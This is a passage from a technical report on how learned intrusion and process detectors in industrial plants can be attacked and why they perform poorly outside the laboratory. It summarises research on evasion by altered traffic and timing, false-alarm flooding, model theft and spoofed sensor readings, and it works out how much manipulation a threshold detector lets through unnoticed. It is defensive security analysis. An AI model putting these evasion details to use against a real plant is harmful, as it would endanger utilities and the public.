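An attacker with administrator rights on the gateway can defeat the detector without using machine learning. They can replace the model, stop it, or raise the alarm threshold, for example from 4 to 40. With the higher threshold, the detector keeps running and logging scores but no longer raises alarms.

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which is reasonable for a taxonomy because a detector with fixed rules would be just as exposed. A plant's risk assessment still has to include them, since the attackers in Poland had this kind of access to routers and firewalls. The access these attacks require is therefore better documented than for any other attack described here, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it to alter a model.

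The same access lets an attacker steal the model. The 40-kilobyte file has little resale value, but anyone with a copy can test altered inputs against it on their own computer, as often as they like, without leaving a trace in the plant's logs. A black-box attacker who steals the model gains white-box access to it, which also helps them attack other customers if the vendor sold them the same model.

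An attacker can also steal a model without access to its file by sending it many inputs and learning from the outputs, which NIST calls model extraction. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) cites an experiment in which Yan and colleagues built a substitute for a network detector by observing only which traffic it accepted or rejected. Traffic designed to fool the substitute also fooled the original detector more than 75% of the time, on average, across the eight detectors they attacked. Those detectors were for office networks, and the method depends on seeing the detector's decisions.

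Finally, an attacker can exhaust a small device by sending inputs that make the model use unusually large amounts of time or power, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack. Researchers have shown this with neural networks for images and text, and the attacker needs only the ability to send inputs. The attack is probably less effective against small detectors, because a decision tree or a small fixed network does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every input.

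Traffic volume is the more likely problem. A detector might run on a wireless sensor that is awake 1% of the time and has a battery that lasts five years. If incoming traffic kept the sensor constantly awake, and it used nearly all its power while awake, the battery would run out in about 18 days and the plant would lose both the sensor and the detector. This estimate is for a hypothetical device, and measured cases for learned detectors in OT seem to be lacking.

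### Why traffic and readings are harder to alter than pixels

Much of the early work on evasion used photographs, which are easy for an attacker to alter. The attacker can set each pixel to any brightness in a fixed range, regardless of the pixels around it, and people can't see a small change to each of thousands of pixels.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that take tables as input. In a table, some fields can't change, others accept only certain values, and many depend on each other. A network detector's input is such a table, with a row for each connection and columns such as its duration, port numbers and number of packets (the small units in which networks send data).

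A connection that sends 100 packets in 10 seconds has a rate of 10 packets a second. A program that edits the table directly can change the rate to 4 without changing the packet count or duration. The model may then classify the connection as harmless, but no real connection could produce that row. Ennaji and colleagues found that when conventional attacks edited the table without having to keep the values consistent, roughly 44% to 67% of the altered rows were arithmetically impossible.

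The sender of the traffic also controls only part of the table. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) used a 13-column version in which an attacker could set three columns directly. Five more depended on those three and on the other side's replies. The attacker could not control the last five, which included the size of the replies. The altered traffic must also still work as an attack, and a flood slowed to a trickle to avoid notice no longer overwhelms its target.

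False readings sent to a process detector have to be physically consistent with each other. While the waterworks' pump runs, the reservoir level should rise by about a centimetre a minute, so a false level has to fit the reported pump state. This constraint is weaker when the readings share a source, and the gateway gets both the level and the pump state from the same controller. An intruder with a login there could report that the pump is off and the level is slowly falling while the reservoir fills, and the detector would find the readings consistent. A separate meter on the pump's motor current, wired straight to the gateway, would show that the pump was running.

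Ennaji and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2020 on this point. Zizzo and colleagues found that an attacker could hide real attacks on a water-treatment test system by falsifying an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors. They gave their attacker inside knowledge of the model. Erba and colleagues found that simply replaying old, innocent readings worked poorly once the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored values. A method that first learned how the readings depend on one another did better with fewer, and it ran in real time on an industrial test system. Both experiments took for granted that the attacker could rewrite what the sensors reported. (Attackers can also falsify a reading very slowly, which is a question of how long they can afford to wait.)

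Detectors that use camera images are closer to the photograph case. Vassilev and colleagues mention models that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs and others that misidentified people because of their glasses. But an intruder at a fence usually can't edit the pixels, so they have to carry or wear whatever changes the image.

### An outsider who imitates the network

Debicha and colleagues tested an attacker who starts outside an IoT network and never sees its detector. This attacker trains a substitute detector on similar traffic, alters malicious traffic until the substitute classifies it as harmless, and relies on the real detector making the same mistake.

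The experiment used two public traffic datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. The researchers split each dataset equally between the defender and the attacker, and trained four common kinds of model on each side. Every model scored above 90% on unaltered test traffic. On the altered traffic, the defender's average detection rate was between 49% and 64%, depending on the model.

The averages conceal poor detection of some attacks. For XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, detection of distributed denial-of-service traffic (attempts to overload a target from multiple sources) fell from 100% to 14% in BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% in ToN-IoT. All four models detected fewer than 10% of backdoor attacks, which here means hidden remote access to a machine, not backdoor poisoning.

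These results are probably close to the best an outsider could hope for. Both halves of each dataset came from the same laboratory network, with the same devices and attack tools, and the two sides' models differed in accuracy by at most about one percentage point. A real outsider would have to imitate a plant they had never been inside. Access to such similar data is much more realistic for a mass-market product, because an attacker can buy one. The study also used recordings, so it can't show how the altered attacks would fare against live equipment.

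### Changing only the timing

In October 2026, Ennaji and colleagues described an attack that requires less information. It exploits the short time windows in which detectors score traffic. The attacker changes when their own messages go out but not what they contain, so that some fall into a neighbouring window and the numbers for both windows shift. The attacker never queries the detector and needs no recording of the target's normal traffic, but must make a reasonable guess at the window length.

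The researchers tested this attack on a random forest, a small neural network and XGBoost. They used ToN-IoT and a newer industrial dataset recorded on a test network of 40 devices, which together cover 14 categories of attack. The table lists four of these categories under the largest timing change tested. Each figure is the share of previously detected windows that escaped detection after the change.

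| Attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service from multiple sources (newer collection) | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| Reconnaissance (newer collection) | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Ransomware (ToN-IoT) | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| Scanning (ToN-IoT) | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

The effect ranges from nearly total to nearly nothing, depending on whether the malicious traffic spans many windows and has messages near the boundaries between them. The neural network did worst more often than the tree-based models, but it was also less accurate to start with in some categories.

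The highest figures overstate how often attacks escape detection. Slow attacks send few messages, so a shift in timing can leave a window empty, and the researchers' main count treats an empty window as an escape even though the model had nothing to score. They also counted windows rather than whole attacks, so an attack missed in one window but caught in the next still adds an escape to the count.

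On backdoor traffic, the larger shifts fooled the detectors most but were also easier to catch. Four monitors that look for odd timing together missed 84% of the altered traffic at the smallest shift and only 34% at the largest.

Both this study and the March one ran XGBoost on ToN-IoT. Changing only the timing hid almost none of the dataset's distributed denial-of-service traffic. The March attacker, who could also change the number and size of packets and had a substitute model to practise on, cut detection from 96% to 38%. The comparison is rough because the studies computed their features differently, but it suggests that much of an attack's success depends on how much access the researchers give the attacker.

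### What laboratory attackers have that real ones lack

Ennaji and colleagues cite an analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues of what an attacker would need in practice. Many studies assume the attacker can read or change the features a detector computes, but real attackers rarely can, because those values exist only inside the detector.

Black-box attacks often assume that the attacker can query the detector repeatedly. For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues ran an attack of this kind against their random forest. It beat the timing attack on backdoor traffic but needed 29,120 queries there. Across categories, the number of queries ranged from 10 to 328,870. Each query is a suspicious input that the defender can log.

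To practise evading a detector, an attacker must also be able to see its decisions. The sender can see them when the detector blocks traffic, because the connection either goes through or fails, but not when it only sends alarms to a control room. Besides the risk of stopping legitimate traffic, automatic blocking therefore lets outsiders test ways to evade the detector.

Another timing attack, TANTRA, evaded its target detectors 99.99% of the time on average. It first needed a recording of the target network's normal traffic. An outsider wouldn't have one, but the intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant were in the network for eleven days and could have made one. So how realistic such an assumption is depends on how much access the attacker already has.

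White-box experiments are still useful. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume the attacker has complete knowledge in order to test a system against the worst possible attacker. A 90% success rate in such a test is the chance of fooling the detector once the attacker has everything the experiment supplied, not the overall chance that the detector will be fooled.

### The alert queue

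In a false-alarm attack, the attacker reverses the usual aim and tries to make the detector flag harmless inputs. NIST's March 2025 index of attacks on predictive AI has no entry for it. Like evasion, it relies on altered inputs to cause wrong answers, but the harm is that it uses up the defender's attention.

In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) tested an attack that makes detectors flag valid messages. They ran the test in January on four published neural-network detectors. The attacker controls one sensor on the network and knows nothing about the detector. The sensor sends valid but unusual messages over MQTT, a protocol that many industrial sensors use to report readings. Ahsan and Liu generated 83,016 such messages between two laboratory computers over about eleven and a half hours, and the receiving server accepted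 them as normal. Three of the detectors flagged all of the messages as attacks, and the fourth flagged 80%.

The training data seems to be largely the cause. All four detectors learned from one public collection in which about a fifth of the harmless packets were MQTT and none of the attacks were. The models were almost perfectly confident about ordinary MQTT messages but misclassified odd ones. Retraining on the odd messages fixed this but made the detectors worse at recognising several real attacks. The experiment used only unencrypted messages, and encryption would have changed the data the detectors saw.

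The study's best-known figure, a delay of up to about two hours a day in investigating real alerts, comes from a simulation. Ahsan and Liu modelled a security team that can handle 120 alerts an hour and receives 115 to 119. They found that false alarms raised the total waiting time of all genuine alerts from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in a simulated day. With roughly 2,800 alerts a day, the extra wait is about 2.5 seconds per alert.

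The simulation may also understate the problem, because it held the total number of alerts constant by replacing genuine alerts with false alarms, whereas a real attacker would add false alarms to the genuine alerts. Suppose a team that can handle 120 alerts an hour receives 117 genuine ones, and the attacker adds 19 more. The team falls behind by 16 an hour, and after a day the backlog is 384 alerts. The next genuine alert then waits more than three hours. However, a sensible team would soon notice that the extra alerts looked alike and came from the same sensor, and would be right to investigate it, since the attacker controls it. Ahsan and Liu point out that an attacker with several devices could spread the false alarms among them.

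A small waterworks has no such team, just an operator who already gets about ten false alarms a week. An attacker might need to trigger only a few more a day before the operator stops checking alarms.

### The attacks compared

The table gives the lost property in NIST's terms where they fit.

| Attack class | Access needed | Property lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Influence on readings or traffic while the plant records training data | Integrity or availability | Good for other security tools since 2006; no documented case in OT |
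| Backdoor in the model | Training data or source code, plus later inputs | Integrity | Laboratory work, mostly outside OT |
| Tampered model file or update | A supplier, an update channel or a device in federated training | Integrity or availability | Well-understood in principle; no documented case in OT |
| Tampering with the device | Administrator rights, or a compromised hardware component | Integrity or availability | Attackers have had administrator rights; no known use against a model |
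| Model theft | The stored file, or many queries with visible answers | Privacy | Shown by query against office-network detectors |
| Exhausting inputs | Ability to send inputs to the device | Availability | Shown for image and text models; untested for small detectors |
| Evasion with altered traffic | Control of one's own traffic, and data much like the target's | Integrity | Debicha and colleagues: detection fell from above 90% to 49–64% on recorded traffic |
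| Evasion by timing | Control of when one's own messages go out | Integrity | Ennaji and colleagues: from almost no effect to 96% of windows, depending on the traffic |
| Evasion with false readings | Ability to rewrite several sensor values | Integrity | Shown on test systems, in one case with inside knowledge of the model |
| False-alarm attack | One compromised device, unencrypted messages | Staff attention | Ahsan and Liu: 80–100% of harmless messages flagged; delays only simulated |

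## How reliable are learned detectors outside the laboratory?

Most alarms from a learned detector in a real plant will be false, even if the detector works as well there as it did in the laboratory. It usually works less well, because published accuracy figures come from tests that are easier than real operation.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the network detector at the hypothetical waterworks scores about a dozen connections per second, or roughly one million traffic windows a day. On a day when someone attacks the station, 10 of those windows are malicious. With a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags an average of 9.9 malicious windows and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the day's alarms are real. Checking every alarm would take the operator about 84 hours at five minutes each.

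With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the calculation is:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.0098$$

Researchers call this share precision. People tend to overestimate it because they see the 99% and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The table varies one or two of the numbers at a time.

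| Change | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Malicious windows a day | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false positives | 99% | 0.01% | 10 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| A hundred times fewer | 99% | 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| The same, with half the detection | 50% | 0.001% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
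| A hundred times more attacks | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

The false-positive rate has to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, for half of the alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate hardly increases that share. A detector that misses half the malicious windows but seldom raises a false alarm gives the operator a much more useful list of alarms than the original detector does. Attacks would have to become a hundred times more common to raise the share of real alarms as much as the lower false-positive rate does.

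Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, only 66% of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. He had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

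Accuracy, the share of all windows that a detector classifies correctly, hides the problem. The waterworks' detector is 99.9% accurate, but a gateway that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, because it would misclassify only 10 windows in a million.

The arithmetic somewhat overstates the operator's problem, because it counts windows, while people respond to incidents. The gateway could merge neighbouring alarms, or wait until it has flagged three windows in a row from the same device. False alarms usually come in runs, because a new laptop or a changed setting looks odd in every window. If they occurred at random, three in a row would almost never happen. How much merging shortens the list therefore has to be measured on the actual network.

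Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate, more than two decades after Axelsson's work. A recent example is *From Detection to Response* (2026), which describes a detector with 99.84% accuracy on one dataset and presents a false-positive rate below 5% as critical for preventing alert fatigue. A 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms a day at the waterworks.

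### Test data that is too easy

The calculation so far depends on the 99% figure being accurate. Such figures usually come from datasets that researchers recorded on purpose-built test networks, because releasing real traffic exposes private information and nobody can be sure which parts of it are malicious.

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, manually examined seven of the most cited network intrusion detection datasets and found serious design problems in all of them. In CIC IDS 2017, every denial-of-service attack hit the same web page. As a result, 97% of the reply sizes were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in harmless traffic. A model can score nearly perfectly by learning that size, which would not help it detect attacks anywhere else.

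One study tested LUCID, a well-known neural-network detector, using 100 input values. A random forest with three inputs got the same F1 score, 0.997. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, where 1 is perfect. LUCID may well do better than the random forest on a harder test, but this dataset can't show that.

Another dataset, UNSW-NB15, has a similar weakness. The protocol and a counter that limits how far a packet may travel separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, though neither has much to do with how the attacks work. This weakness makes evasion attacks, as well as detectors, look more effective than they are. Flood and colleagues changed only fields like these in the attack records and fooled every model they tried, outperforming a sophisticated published evasion method. Their list of flawed datasets also includes BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, on which Debicha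 and colleagues ran their evasion experiments, so those results may partly reflect peculiarities of the data.

Edge-IIoTset, which Ahsan and Liu call the most widely adopted benchmark for IoT networks and use in their false-alarm experiment, has a different gap. MQTT appears in about 20% of its harmless packets but in none of its 14 attack classes. The test portion has the same gap, so a model scores higher if it treats all ordinary MQTT traffic as safe, and the test doesn't show how it would handle an intruder who sends harmful commands over MQTT.

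#### Leakage

Researchers commonly shuffle a dataset and hold back, say, 30% of it for testing. This works badly when an automated tool has launched the same attack thousands of times, because the model is then tested on records nearly identical to those it was trained on. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets, most of them from leading conferences, and none commented on this problem or changed its test procedure to address it.

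Shuffling also mixes past and future data. A model trained on Thursday's traffic and tested on Tuesday's has an advantage that no installed detector has.

Such mistakes are common across security research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) identified ten of them in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They reviewed 30 papers from the previous decade's top conferences and reported the results in the journal version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that came from the test data or would not yet have been available in practice. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems. The researchers who had written the papers were then surveyed. Those who replied generally agreed with the findings, and 92% said that laboratory-only evaluation is frequent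 in security research.

The same team examined Kitsune, a neural-network detector meant for small IoT devices. Its test recording covers 119 minutes on a network of three computers and nine IoT devices, where the Mirai botnet starts to spread after 74 minutes. They compared Kitsune with a simple rule that counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusually high or low counts. At low false-positive rates, the rule beat Kitsune, which computes 115 features for every packet. Counting was enough because the infection was so noisy and harmless traffic stopped so abruptly when it began. A quieter intruder would probably evade the counting rule, and Kitsune might catch them, but the recording doesn't include one.

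#### Attacks that the model has never seen

Operators often buy learned detectors to catch attacks that no fixed rule describes. The usual test doesn't measure this ability, because the model is tested on the same types of attack it was trained on. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined several published detectors for industrial networks, where detection rates above 99% are typical, and removed one type of attack at a time from the training data. For some types, the detection rate for the missing attack fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

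These are the worst cases, and a model can detect some unfamiliar attacks because they closely resemble familiar ones. Still, a buyer who sees "99% of attacks detected" should ask whether the model was trained on the same kinds of attack.

### Scoring a whole attack from one lucky moment

Process detectors are also harder to score, because an attack on physical equipment lasts for many consecutive readings and a detector may flag only some of them. For years, most researchers used a rule called point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching every moment of an attack if it flags any one of them.

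There is a sensible idea behind the rule, since an operator needs only one alarm to go and look. But it gives a large advantage to detectors that flag things at random. Consider an attack that lasts 500 readings and a "detector" that flags 1% of all readings by rolling dice. The chance that it hits the attack at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

so after adjustment it will usually get credit for the whole attack, although it really flagged about five readings out of 500. Its false positives stay at 1%. Longer attacks make the dice look better still.

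*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) tested random anomaly scores on two datasets: SWaT, from a small working water-treatment plant built for security research, and WADI, from a larger water-distribution testbed. With point adjustment, the random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as the best published methods. Without it, they reached 0.216 and 0.109. Attacks fill 12.3% of the SWaT test data and 5.8% of WADI's, so flagging every point gives about the same F1 as the unadjusted random scores. A published F1 of 0.3 on SWaT without adjustment is therefore poor but better than chance, while a 0.95 with adjustment could come from a good detector or from random scores.

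Researchers have since proposed replacement metrics. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six collections and found that random scores could not fool any of them if the researcher reported a single run, but could fool some if the researcher ran a method many times and published the best result. With affiliation-F1, a popular replacement, random scores came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the test recordings when Lyu kept the best of three tries, and on 98% with the best of 41. Metrics built directly on precision and detection rate barely changed with repeated tries on nearly all of the collections.

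Comparing products by their headline figures is nearly pointless, because a low score on a fair test can be more informative than a high score on an unfair one. Earlier studies reviewed in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) showed that detector rankings can change substantially with the metric and the test procedure.

### Training on one network and testing on another

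A stricter test is to train a model on one network's traffic and apply it unchanged to a different network, as happens when a vendor sells the same trained model to many utilities.

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, published in July 2026, reports how the four models of 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes performed on data from other networks. They were trained on Edge-IIoTset, then tested on Gotham, a recording of 104 IoT devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. Their F1 scores fell from 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The table shows the ranges across the four models, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

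| Tested on | Attacks in the data | Detection rate | Alarms that were real | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (home) | about 50% | 95% | 99% | under 1% |
| Gotham | 10.6% | 46–61% | 11–18% | 34–56% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 67–98% | 5–7% | 98–99% |

On the industrial testbed, the models flagged nearly every record. One of them caught 98% of the attacks but also flagged 99% of the harmless records. Attacks made up 7.2% of the records it flagged and 7.3% of all records, so an alarm gave an operator essentially no information about whether a record was an attack.

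Much of the failure arises because the models relied mostly on port categories (a port is a number that identifies which program a message is for). One model's most important feature, a missing destination port, appeared in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training dataset but in 0.42% of Gotham's attacks and 0.09% of the industrial testbed's. The researchers had replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to prevent this kind of shortcut, but the models still learned a coarser version of it.

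This was a harsh test because the three datasets shared so few fields that the models got only 16 crude inputs. The industrial recording lacked four of those, which the researchers filled with zeros. A commercial detector would have richer data and might transfer better, but other researchers have seen similar drops with other models.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested three older kinds of model on UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. A random forest was 95.1% accurate within the first dataset and 99.8% within the second, but only 38% to 40% accurate when trained on one and tested on the other, which is worse than random guessing. Logistic regression was 77.8% accurate when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT, but its other figures imply that it flagged practically every record and reached that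 accuracy only because about 78% of the records were attacks.

The term "cross-dataset generalisation" is often used for a weaker kind of evidence. *From Detection to Response* uses it for a result of 95.3% accuracy on a second dataset. The study adjusted how it balanced the training data for each dataset, which suggests that the model learned from the second dataset before the test. The result shows that the design can work on two datasets, but not that a model trained on one can work on the other.

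#### Does local training fix it?

Training on the plant's own traffic is a partial remedy. In the July study, the researchers gave the four models labelled samples from Gotham. The decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64 with 14,805 samples, but smaller amounts did not help. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 samples and then got worse with more. Another improved slightly, to 0.29, and the last did not improve.

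None came close to 0.97. These samples also included labelled attacks from the new network, which would be hard to get in practice. The waterworks has years of harmless traffic but probably no recorded attacks, so an installer would have to stage some or bring them from elsewhere, and bringing them from elsewhere would reintroduce the original problem.

Detectors that learn only what is normal on a particular network avoid this difficulty because they don't carry over shortcuts from laboratory data. However, they flag everything unusual, including a contractor's new laptop, so the base-rate problem is worst for them.

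### Process detectors on real equipment

Process detectors normally learn from data collected at the plant they protect, so how well they transfer between sites matters less. The main question is whether results from small, tidy test systems hold on larger, messier equipment.

Learned detectors seem to perform worse on larger systems. A process detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scored an F1 of 0.832 on the SWaT testbed and 0.615 on the larger WADI testbed, where it was still the best of the methods compared. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of such methods, reports that two of them performed 23% and 52% worse on WADI than on SWaT. The review attributes these drops to the methods' reliance on models or assumptions that break down as a system becomes more complex.

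At a realistic base rate, even the detector with the good SWaT result would raise mostly false alarms. Its F1 of 0.832 and published detection rate of 76.6% imply that 91% of its alarms were real. If attacks filled 12.3% of the test data, as in the version that Kim and colleagues used, the false-positive rate was about 1%. At that rate, the waterworks would get about 15 false alarms a day from its 1,440 one-minute windows. If it suffered one hour-long attack a year, the detector would flag about 46 minutes of the attack and roughly 5,600 harmless minutes, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, compared with 91% in the testbed.

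*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) comes closer to field conditions than any of these. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. He designed the disturbances to match what an attacker might do and built them the same way for both systems. He fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1%, which gives the waterworks operator ten false alarms a week.

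On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the older statistical methods detected every instance of six of the seven disturbances, while the neural networks detected at least 89% of instances for only two. Detection rates were lower on the real facility, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks again did worst.

The two systems share no equipment, so some of the gap may come from the different processes rather than from the difference between simulation and reality. The facility also ran at a steady state, which is easier to model than a reservoir whose level changes with the town's water use. The neural networks' poor performance is consistent with the earlier result in which a packet-counting rule beat Kitsune. Plant operators choosing a detector should ask for a comparison with a simple statistical rule, which also takes much less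 computing power to run on a gateway.

### Drift

A detector that passes a fair test on the plant where it will be used can still get worse as conditions change. This drift can have physical causes, such as a worn pump or a new housing estate that uses more water. It can also come from the network, when someone replaces a controller or a vendor's update changes how often devices exchange messages. Attackers change their methods too, and a model trained on older attacks may miss new ones.

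The waterworks example shows how one change can make a detector both raise false alarms and miss attacks. The process detector learned that the level rises by 1.0 centimetre a minute while the pump runs. Two years later the pump has worn, and the level rises by only 0.6.

While the pump runs normally, every prediction is now too high by 0.4 centimetres. A shortfall of 0.9 centimetres on a hot evening used to score 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, below the threshold of 4. The extra 0.4 makes the shortfall 1.3 centimetres, which scores 4.3 and raises a false alarm.

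Now suppose that the controller again reports the pump as off while it is running. With the pump off, the detector expects a fall of 0.5 centimetres. With the new pump the water rose by 1.0 and the event scored 5. With the worn pump it rises by 0.6, so the score is

$$\frac{|0.6 - (-0.5)|}{0.3} \approx 3.7$$

and the operator hears nothing. The detector has become noisier about ordinary evenings and blind to the event it was there to catch, though nobody has touched the software.

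Operators will notice the extra false alarms but not the missed events, because a detector that has lost sensitivity looks the same as one monitoring a plant where nothing is wrong. An operator annoyed by the false alarms may naturally raise the threshold to stop them, which makes the detector miss even more events.

Operators can notice drift before anything goes wrong if they monitor the scores as well as the alarms. In this example, the typical score while the pump runs would rise from about 1 towards 1.3 or more over two years, long before the number of alarms became a concern. A sudden jump in scores usually means that someone changed something, such as adding a new device, and a swing that returns each summer means that the training recording was too short to include a summer. Operators can also replay a recorded or staged event every few months and check whether it still scores above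 the threshold. Only this last check measures missed events directly, and only for the events replayed.

Learned tools for spotting drift have the same weaknesses as the detectors they monitor. Flood and colleagues repeated a test of CADE, a leading method for recognising traffic unlike its training data. Each attack in the dataset happened within a short period, and the original experiment had included timestamps in the input. With the timestamps, CADE scored an F1 of 0.87 on password-guessing attacks and above 0.999 on intrusions from inside the network. Without them, those scores fell to 0.12 and 0.05. On a corrected version of the dataset without timestamps, CADE did very well on two of the three attack types but failed completely on password guessing. CADE can therefore recognise some unfamiliar attacks, but the original results gave little indication of which ones.

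Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it gives an intruder in the network a chance to corrupt the new data. It can also teach the detector to treat a fault as normal. If the waterworks retrains on data from the worn pump, it will stop the false alarms that were the only sign the pump needed replacing.

### Evidence from working plants

No operator of a power, water or transport network appears to have published both the detection rate and the false-positive rate of a learned detector in live use. The SANS Institute's survey of OT practitioners comes closest, but it counts only discovered incidents and does not report false alarms.

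At the large Polish heat plant, nobody closed off the network after a correct alarm about password theft. CERT Polska does not say how many other alarms the staff were getting at the time, so it is unclear whether the base-rate problem contributed.

Axelsson thought the situation would get worse because computers would log more data while intrusions would not increase as fast. An IoT network with thousands of sensors that send data frequently fits this prediction. However, the machines in a plant repeat themselves far more than office workers do, which should make a very low false-positive rate easier to reach. Sommer and Paxson warned in 2010 that the diversity of real traffic makes it hard to reproduce a laboratory trade-off between detection and false alarms in deployment. A pump house has less diverse traffic than most networks, but nobody has shown publicly how much less.

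Operators can measure the false-positive rate themselves by having the detector write to a log and checking what it flags. At a million windows a day, a rate of one in 100,000 produces about ten false alarms daily, so a week is enough for a reasonable estimate. The process detector scores only 1,440 windows a day, so at the same rate it would raise one false alarm every 69 days, and the estimate would take a year or more. The detection rate is much harder to measure because it requires attacks or faults, and plants rarely have enough real ones. Staged events can be used instead, but a claim about safety would need a great many of them.

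## How much harm can an attack do before the detector notices?

A detection rate covers only the attacks staged for the test. An attacker who knows how a process detector works can keep a manipulation just under its threshold, and the detection rate against that attacker is zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes calculating how far such an attacker could push the equipment per unit of time without setting off an alarm, and plotting the result against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is the one that allows less hidden manipulation.

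One experiment used a room-sized water-treatment plant where a pump doses acid to keep the pH near 7. Below a pH of 5, the water damages membranes and pipes. A linear model of the process, combined with a test that adds up the model's errors over time, caught every attack in the first round. The attacker was then given full knowledge of the model and the alarm threshold. Against a linear model, this attacker could get the pH below 5 in under three minutes without an alarm. Against the most detailed model tested, doing so took more than five minutes.

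### Adding up small errors

A residual is the reported value minus the detector's prediction. In the hypothetical waterworks, the detector predicts the water level one minute ahead by adding 10 mm to the last reported level if the pump is running, or subtracting 5 mm if it is off. If the reported level goes from 3.500 to 3.507 metres while the pump runs, the residual is −3 mm. The next prediction starts from 3.507, so later residuals don't include the missing 3 mm. After ten such minutes, the reported level is 30 mm below the real one.

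The process detector described earlier checks each minute separately. Its predictions are usually off by 3 mm and its threshold is four times that error, so it ignores any residual up to 12 mm. At 12 mm a minute, an attacker could hide a 500 mm rise in 42 minutes. With the pump running, the water takes 50 minutes to rise that far, from the normal stop at 4.0 metres to the float switch at 4.5 metres. A careful attacker could therefore hide the whole rise, and the detector would give the operator no extra time.

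Urbina and colleagues call such a test stateless, and found that most earlier research used one. The usual alternative is the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total S:

$$S(k+1) = \max(0,\; S(k) + |r(k)| - d)$$

r(k) is the residual in minute k, and d is an allowance subtracted every minute so that ordinary errors don't accumulate in S. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold T, and S then restarts from zero. Without the maximum with zero, S could become negative during a quiet week, and a later attack could then add more to S before raising an alarm.

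Suppose d is 1 mm, T is 20 mm, and an attacker adds 3 mm of error to the reported level each minute. S grows by 2 mm a minute and passes T in the eleventh minute, when the reported level is 33 mm wrong.

### The most that can stay hidden

The maximum can only raise the total, so S(k+1) is always at least S(k) + |r(k)| − d. Adding this up over n minutes, from a starting total of zero or more, gives

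$$S(n) \ge \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} |r(k)| - n\,d$$

If there has been no alarm, S(n) is at most T, and therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} |r(k)| \le n\,d + T$$

Because the predictor restarts from each reported reading, the gap between the reported and the real level is the sum of the residuals, provided that the predictor is right about how the water behaves. The gap can't exceed n·d + T. With a margin of 500 mm between the normal stop and the float switch, the hidden error can use up the whole margin once

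$$n = \frac{500 - 20}{1} = 480 \text{ minutes}$$

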